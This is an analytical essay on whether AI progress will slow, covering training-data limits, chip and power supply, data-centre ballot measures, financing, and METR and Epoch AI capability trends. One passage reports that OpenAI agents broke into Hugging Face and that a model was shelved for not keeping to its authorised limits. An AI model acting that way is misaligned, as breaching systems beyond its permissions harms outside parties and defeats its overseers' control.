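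The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in just under four years. The full model gives a median date of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, or about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. New writing won't keep up with demand, because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

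Without any other source of data, the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as large as Grok 4's. The 2030 baseline of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice that stock, because a run of *C* operations with 20 tokens per parameter uses √(20*C*/6) tokens. Epoch AI filled the gap with images and video, which it thought might add roughly 400 trillion tokens, but it is uncertain how much pictures would improve a model's reasoning. Private messages and closed social networks hold more text than the open web, but using them would be a grave breach of privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even all of that text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

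### Repeating text and generating more

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how far repetition can stretch a limited supply. They trained small models on the same text between one and 16 times and compared them with models that had read only fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U′ − U)/(D − U)

- *U* is the number of different tokens in the training text.
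- *D* is the total number the model reads, counting repeats.
- *U′* is the amount of fresh text that would have produced the same loss.

If reading a billion tokens twice gives a model the same loss as reading 1.9 billion different tokens once, the second reading is worth 0.9 times as much as the same amount of new text. Chai and Xiong found values between 0.87 and 1.02 for a second reading. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about five readings at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter.

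If each repeat counts for half as much as the first reading, five readings are worth 1 + 4 × ½, or three times the original text. Villalobos and colleagues already included a factor for repetition, and three is at the low end of it, so repetition does not push their date back.

Chai and Xiong also found something close to a ceiling. For a fixed pool of 500 million tokens, their fitted curve reaches its lowest loss with a model of 164 million parameters and just over five readings. Beyond that, using more compute for a bigger model or further readings makes the predictions worse. A 2023 study, as summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), was a little more hopeful, finding that four readings did almost no harm and useful gains continued until about 16. Chai and Xiong's ceiling applies to a fixed pool of text and a single training recipe, and their largest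 models had about 2 billion parameters, so it may be different for a model hundreds of times as big. It does show that compute alone can't replace new data indefinitely.

Models can also write their own training text. If each generation learns mainly from the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which is called model collapse. Mixing in human writing reduces this risk. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with more than a thousand models, in which rephrased web pages worked best when they made up about 30% of the training mixture. Models trained only on rephrased text did worse than models trained on natural text. In another experiment, synthetic mathematics stopped helping at around 300 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the effective stock of human text. *Generating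 Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), however, reports that synthetic text that stays faithful to human originals can keep pre-training going without collapse.

Synthetic data is most promising in mathematics and coding, where a program can pick out the correct solutions. Epoch AI estimated, very speculatively, that making enough good data this way would double the compute needed for a training run. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would delay the run by six months. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably overcome the shortage of text. That seems right for work that a program can check, but nobody has shown that it holds for other work, where imperfect checking could make the quality of synthetic data level off however much compute developers use.

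### Chips and memory

The bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Epoch AI assumed that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100% and that new chips would be 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. It has since measured growth within that range, at about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onwards, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

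Memory has been scarce. Much of the early growth in high-bandwidth memory came from converting capacity that had made ordinary memory, so a shortage of one can become a shortage of the other. In his blog post *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson notes that the price of one common kind of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects relief when new factories open in 2028, though this is only one person's forecast.

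Demand for finished chips also exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that use of AI was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, and that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. In November, Epoch AI still described demand as outstripping supply. But output keeps rising, and the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

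The leading developers have been able to add computing power faster than the world's chip supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their growth would then have to slow to the chip industry's pace, even if chip factories met every production target.

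### Electricity and the November ballots

To estimate how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

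That is about 6 gigawatts (GW), compared with the roughly 20 GW that all US data centres drew in 2024. Epoch AI thought a single site might supply 2 to 5 GW by 2030, and a network of sites 2 to 45 GW.

Construction has been fast. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled to 1.9 GW in 2025, and the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027, although much of that will go to answering customers' questions and running experiments. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

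Public opposition to data centres has grown too. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other trackers' counts differ slightly. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts the share of voters against data-centre development at 77%. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW. If every site in the country were capped at that level, a 6 GW training run would need 240 sites.

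These limits have barely slowed construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, while the industry expects to bring 38 GW online by 2027. State law often protects projects already approved, and developers can build elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while their largest ones face delays. However, a ban passed in 2026 mostly affects data centres that would open several years later, so the record so far is weak evidence about 2029. Statewide limits would be harder to avoid than local ones. The governor-elect of Texas has called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

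Developers with enough money can also build their own power stations. Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that gas or solar plants could be ready three to five years after a developer decides to build them. An electricity shortage would therefore delay AI and make it more expensive, but it probably wouldn't stop companies that had the money and were able to wait.

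### Who pays, and for how long?

The 2024 study left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that the 2030 training run requires. Companies have since been willing to spend such sums. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled by June 2026 since the release of GPT-4. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

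That is close to what the companies can fund from their operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course in June to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. To keep raising their spending after that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or ask shareholders for money.

Suppose the AI industry keeps investing $1 trillion a year in chips and buildings that last five years on average. After five years, $1 trillion of equipment would wear out each year. To justify the spending, the industry would need that much annual revenue, plus more to cover electricity, staff and profit. People around the world earn about $60 trillion a year from work, so $1 trillion is about 1.7% of all pay. AI could plausibly earn that much without being anywhere near general intelligence.

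Actual revenue is much lower but growing very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. In the third quarter it spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Those sales could roughly cover one developer's current computing bill, though not its other costs. Investors can learn less from them about the much larger sums going into data centres that have yet to open.

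Paying for more compute each year is harder than paying for the current level. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, capital spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold annually, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth.

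Larger projects also take longer. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors will probably want to see returns from one step before paying for the next, so longer waits mean slower growth. Edelman and Ho calculate that, with these delays, a developer on OpenAI's trend would have $1 trillion of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030.

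The slowdown Edelman and Ho describe had not begun by 2026. They put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors may be more willing to bet ahead of the evidence than Edelman and Ho assumed. Their argument is still a good reason to doubt that such growth can last into the 2030s.

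### How much would slower growth in compute matter?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn a slowdown in computing power into a delay in what AI can do. They measure ability by METR's time horizon and start from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- *Y* is the time horizon at 50% success.
- *C* is the compute used for training.
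- *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *A* triples, a developer needs only a third of the compute for the same result.
- *E* is the compute used for research experiments.
- *F* is whatever function links effective compute, *AC*, to the time horizon.
- *β* and *λ* are positive constants. A larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger *λ* means that experiments help more.

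The second equation is a standard economic model of research. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because the easier ideas have gone. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, and

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The time horizon depends on both training compute and algorithms. Write *γ* for the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

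growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, *g*, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at fairly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* was constant too. The coefficient of *g* is then constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth.

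If *γ* is constant, then for models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from ordinary benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

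A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text, which left the largest short of data. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so with ten times the training compute, models can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If errors per step fell in line with prediction error, the increase would be only 40% to 50%. But two model families are a small sample, and a curve that bends downward fitted the data slightly better still.

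Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Systems would reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because systems are further from that standard and more of the remaining progress would happen during the slowdown. If the downward-bending curve is right, the delays are longer. For example, systems would reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

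As a shorter example, suppose the best system has a time horizon of 16 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours. Reaching the target would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, while compute grows fourfold a year.

| Growth of compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time to reach 167 hours |
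|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 4 months | 14 months |
| Twofold a year (half the growth rate) | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.3-fold a year | 21 months | 6 years |

The last row is roughly what a developer would get from a flat budget if chip performance per dollar kept improving by about 30% a year.

### What the model leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only input to research, which rules out AI systems taking over from human researchers and speeding up progress without more chips. When they add human researchers to the equation in an appendix, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change the result far more. The dates are also outdated, because OpenAI has raised its spending plans since 2025. A later or milder slowdown in compute would shorten the delays.

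The proportional rule has also fit later events poorly. The time horizon used to double every seven months, but its doubling time has since fallen to four. For compute alone to explain that, its growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about elevenfold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing only threefold a year, and Anthropic's fourfold. New methods, probably including the training behind reasoning models, seem to have made each unit of compute more effective. The rule is therefore better at estimating the effect of a change in compute, all else being equal, than at predicting dates.

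Even with no growth in compute, the paper's equations contain no ceiling. If *E* is fixed and *β* is 1, *A* rises by the same amount every year, so progress slows in percentage terms but never stops. It could still feel like a plateau. Suppose algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year, the paper's rough estimate, when compute freezes. Going from 16 hours to 167 would then take almost 140 years with the slope from Llama and Qwen, or about 15 years with the steeper slope needed to explain a four-month doubling time.

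*Slowdown After 2028* makes the case for a long wait of this kind. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out. Progress that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. General intelligence might be decades away if it needs much more compute than developers can gather before the slowdown and if reasoning training doesn't create broad new abilities. Epoch AI also expects growth in frontier compute to slow, but sees no reason for progress to stop, because companies would still add chips every year, replace old ones with better ones and find new ways to use them.

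## Do the measurements show progress slowing?

By late 2026 the best-known measures of AI ability showed no slowdown. On tasks with checkable answers, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, and it has kept up that pace. But several tests have become too easy for the strongest systems, which makes the latest readings less reliable. Records of real research work also show much more modest abilities than the tests do.

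### A score built from many tests

To combine many benchmarks, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability, *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

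A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The size of a point is arbitrary, but on a given benchmark, each one-point rise in *C* multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | Index | Points gained per year since the row above |
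|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

A trend based on four models is crude. Epoch AI estimates that its index rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, 90% faster than before, and 14 points a year from September 2024 to just before GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates are similar, so the safest reading is a steady rise since 2024.

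Anthropic may have sped up more than that. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of that time, as the technology writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so its pace overstates that of the field.

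### Longer and longer tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers pay skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the successful attempts take. An AI system then attempts the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time:

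ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The constant *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours has odds of 1 to 1 on eight-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

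In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its task suite and removed flawed ones. The table's older figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong, and from a podcast interview with a METR researcher, AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR published the figures for the revised suite, most of them in its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

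| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 110 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 290 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
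| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was still somewhat disappointed, because he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, and he saw no very large jumps. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

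METR could not measure Mythos Preview properly because the model failed too few tasks in the revised suite. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the updated data put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about one human working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

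The older figures give a similar pace. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 3.6 hours to about 12 in six months, doubling every 3.4 months. From Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 12 hours to roughly 40 in seven months, doubling every four months. In January 2026, METR estimated a faster doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. The differences could reflect a mild slowdown or, just as easily, the change of tasks.

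### Mathematics and cyberattacks

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest section of the FrontierMath test, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, the best system solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

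The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can keep even a perfect system below 100%. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks without human help. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that progress was faster than its earlier trend. It also calculated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a program can check. Cyberattacks, software and mathematics all have such answers, so reinforcement learning may explain the progress in all three. The agreement between these trends is therefore weaker evidence about AI in general than it seems.

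### Why a chart can flatten without a slowdown

Under the formula behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, benchmark scores saturate (level off near 100%) even if ability keeps rising steadily. If an increase in ability raises a score from 5% to 50%, a second increase of the same size would raise it to 95%, but a third would raise it only to 99.7%. The index partly avoids this problem by adding harder tests, but it can only be as good as the hardest tests available.

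Prediction error has no such maximum score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has begun to publish how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has changed over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.8, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 6.8 equally likely tokens. Published perplexities could show whether pre-training itself is slowing, although companies would have to measure them on the same text for the figures to be comparable.

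Time horizons have no maximum either, but METR can't measure a 40-hour horizon without tasks that take people around 40 hours. These tasks are expensive because someone has to design each one and pay several experts to spend a week on it. If a suite has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Even before Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. It considers horizons above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

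With so few informative tasks, the choice of statistical method also matters more. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in how its fitting program restrained extreme values. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. At a doubling time of four months, 20% equals about five weeks of progress. Corrections this size can therefore change the ranking of two models but can't hide a year-long plateau.

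Safety problems have also distorted these charts by delaying releases, because the charts plot ability against release date. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026), a post by OpenAI, says the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

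Delaying a model's release makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and a company finishes two models eight months apart, so the second has four times the horizon of the first. If the company releases the second model four months late, the chart shows a fourfold rise over a year, and the doubling time appears to be six months. Pausing training does slow progress, but only because the company chose to stop. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week pause leaves the horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been.

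Progress can also speed up in unreleased models without showing up in public measurements. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models in METR's study of Anthropic rule this out. Outsiders can't check this because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

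### Is every doubling worth the same?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve, *f*, which can rise steeply in some places and gently in others:

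ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

All the systems share *f* and *β*, but each has its own ability, *α*. A second version of the model also gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

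To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. The old and new methods gave almost the same results for the strongest systems, so the correction mostly affects results for 2023 and 2024.

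Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they plotted each system's ability, *α*, instead of converting it into minutes, the points almost exactly matched METR's published horizons after rescaling. They suggest that METR's method may have been measuring general ability on its tasks more than literal task length. That is a reason to put more trust in the trend as a record of progress, but less in what it implies about how long a job AI can do.

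The shape of *f* beyond about 30 hours is unknown, because the suite has no tasks longer than that. If the curve has another flat stretch there, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little real improvement in ability. If it gets steeper, the horizon could stall while ability keeps rising steadily. METR's newer, longer tasks will need the same check.

This study also found that repeated attempts at the same task usually had the same result. In 83% of the sets of attempts, either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So a system with a 50% horizon of eight hours mostly succeeds every time on some eight-hour tasks and fails every time on others, and retrying helps less than a 50% chance of success would suggest.

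The human times are uncertain too. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, usually because too few people had succeeded. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to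 test that.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a scale on which each step represents an equal improvement in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that without one, it is hard to establish either that AI is "improving exponentially" or that it is "hitting the wall". The two main measures illustrate this. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, so the same progress would be a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other.

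Each measure can still be compared with its own past. A slowdown would appear as fewer index points gained per year or a longer doubling time, and neither has clearly happened so far.

### Would a levelling curve fit as well?

A past trend can't by itself rule out a plateau. The logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and later levels off, has the formula

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

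- *h* is the time horizon at time *t*.
- *K* is the ceiling.
- *r* is the growth rate at the start, when the ceiling is still far away.
- *t₀* is the date of the inflection point, where growth per month is fastest and *h* is exactly half of *K*.

Differentiating the formula and dividing by *h* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = r × (1 − h/K)

At *h* = 1, a ceiling of 100 gives a growth rate of 0.99*r*, and a ceiling of 1,000 gives 0.999*r*. These rates differ by less than 1%, far less than the uncertainty in any measurement of AI progress. The difference becomes obvious only as *h* approaches the lower ceiling.

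| Horizon *h* | Growth rate with a ceiling of 100 | Growth rate with a ceiling of 1,000 | Growth rate with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% of *r* | 99.9% of *r* | 100% of *r* |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 90 | 10% | 91% | 100% |

Even the inflection point of a logistic curve is easy to miss. The exponential that matches the early part of the curve is K × e^(r(t − t₀)), and dividing the logistic by it gives 1 − h/K, where h is the logistic's value at time t and K is its ceiling. At the inflection point, h is half of K, so the logistic is at half the level of the exponential, or one doubling behind. With a doubling time of four months, that would look much like a model released four months late.

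In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, which would mean progress was already past its fastest phase. METR had also fitted a logistic curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

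The two fits disagree largely because they measure error differently. METR's trend minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 30% miss counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimise squared error in the horizon itself. A 30% miss is about 1 minute for GPT-4 and 41 minutes for GPT-5, so after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts over a thousand times as much. Their curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight line.

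Ge and colleagues calculate that the logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical miss of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But the logistic curve has an extra parameter, and they chose its parameters to minimise this error, while METR did not choose its exponential's parameters that way. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

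Their simple curve nonetheless implies a ceiling of twice its value on 6 June 2025, which can be tested against later models. On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes that April and Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes in early June and its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 290 minutes on the same suite. Anthropic released it five days after the last model in the data, and its score was public before Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026. METR's estimate for any single model has a wide margin of error, so this result alone might have been a fluke. The later models' results are less likely to be flukes. When METR changed its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 56%, and the same increase would raise the ceiling from 200 minutes to a little over five hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was more than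 twice that, and Mythos Preview's was at least three times as long.

The plateau that this curve predicted did not happen. But a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would still fit the data well, and so would an exponential with no ceiling. The failed prediction is evidence against a plateau in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

### Two curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress comes from two technologies. One is the base model and the other is reasoning, and their contributions multiply:

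h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × s(t))

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, *s* is the quality of its reasoning, and *γ₁* and *γ₂* are constants. Models without reasoning have only the first part, *γ₁* × *b*. In the main version, *b* and *s* are both logistic curves. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026.

In the model, a series of S-curves could look like one exponential. When two quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add up. If base ability grows by 5% a month and the reasoning factor by 10%, the total grows by about 15%. As one technology levels off, a newer one can keep the total growing. Once the last one levels off, progress stops unless someone invents another.

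To support this, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of *k* equally steep logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product first grows at *k* times the rate of a single curve, loses roughly one curve's worth of growth at each inflection point, and then levels off. Under these assumptions, the percentage growth rate can only fall. But METR's horizons grew faster over time, with the doubling time shrinking from seven months to about four. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because reasoning contributes nothing until September 2024, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

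Ge and colleagues say openly that their model assumes a plateau. A product of two logistic curves has to level off, so the data can only help to date the plateau. The models' errors are a poor guide to whether a plateau or exponential growth is the right shape. When Ge and colleagues let *b* and *s* grow exponentially instead, the average squared error rose from 204 to 2,875. But that version includes METR's simple exponential as a limiting case, in which reasoning adds nothing. METR's curve has an error of only 340, so the more flexible version could have done at least as well. It scored worse because the program was fitting success rates on individual tasks, not horizons in minutes.

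Ge and colleagues found that this model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, after which METR's curve keeps climbing and theirs levels off. Both forecasts were already too low by February, when Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, it would have been a little under seven hours by early July, or about ten and a half after allowing for the change of suite.

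The model's ceiling also looks too low. A logistic curve at its inflection point has reached half its maximum, so the reasoning factor could not quite double after June 2026. If base ability had more or less levelled off by then, as Ge and colleagues believe, the total would stop below 12 hours, or below 19 with the same allowance. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is about twice the higher limit. That figure is second-hand and comes from another set of tasks, so it isn't conclusive, but it is the best evidence so far from the period in which the two forecasts disagree.

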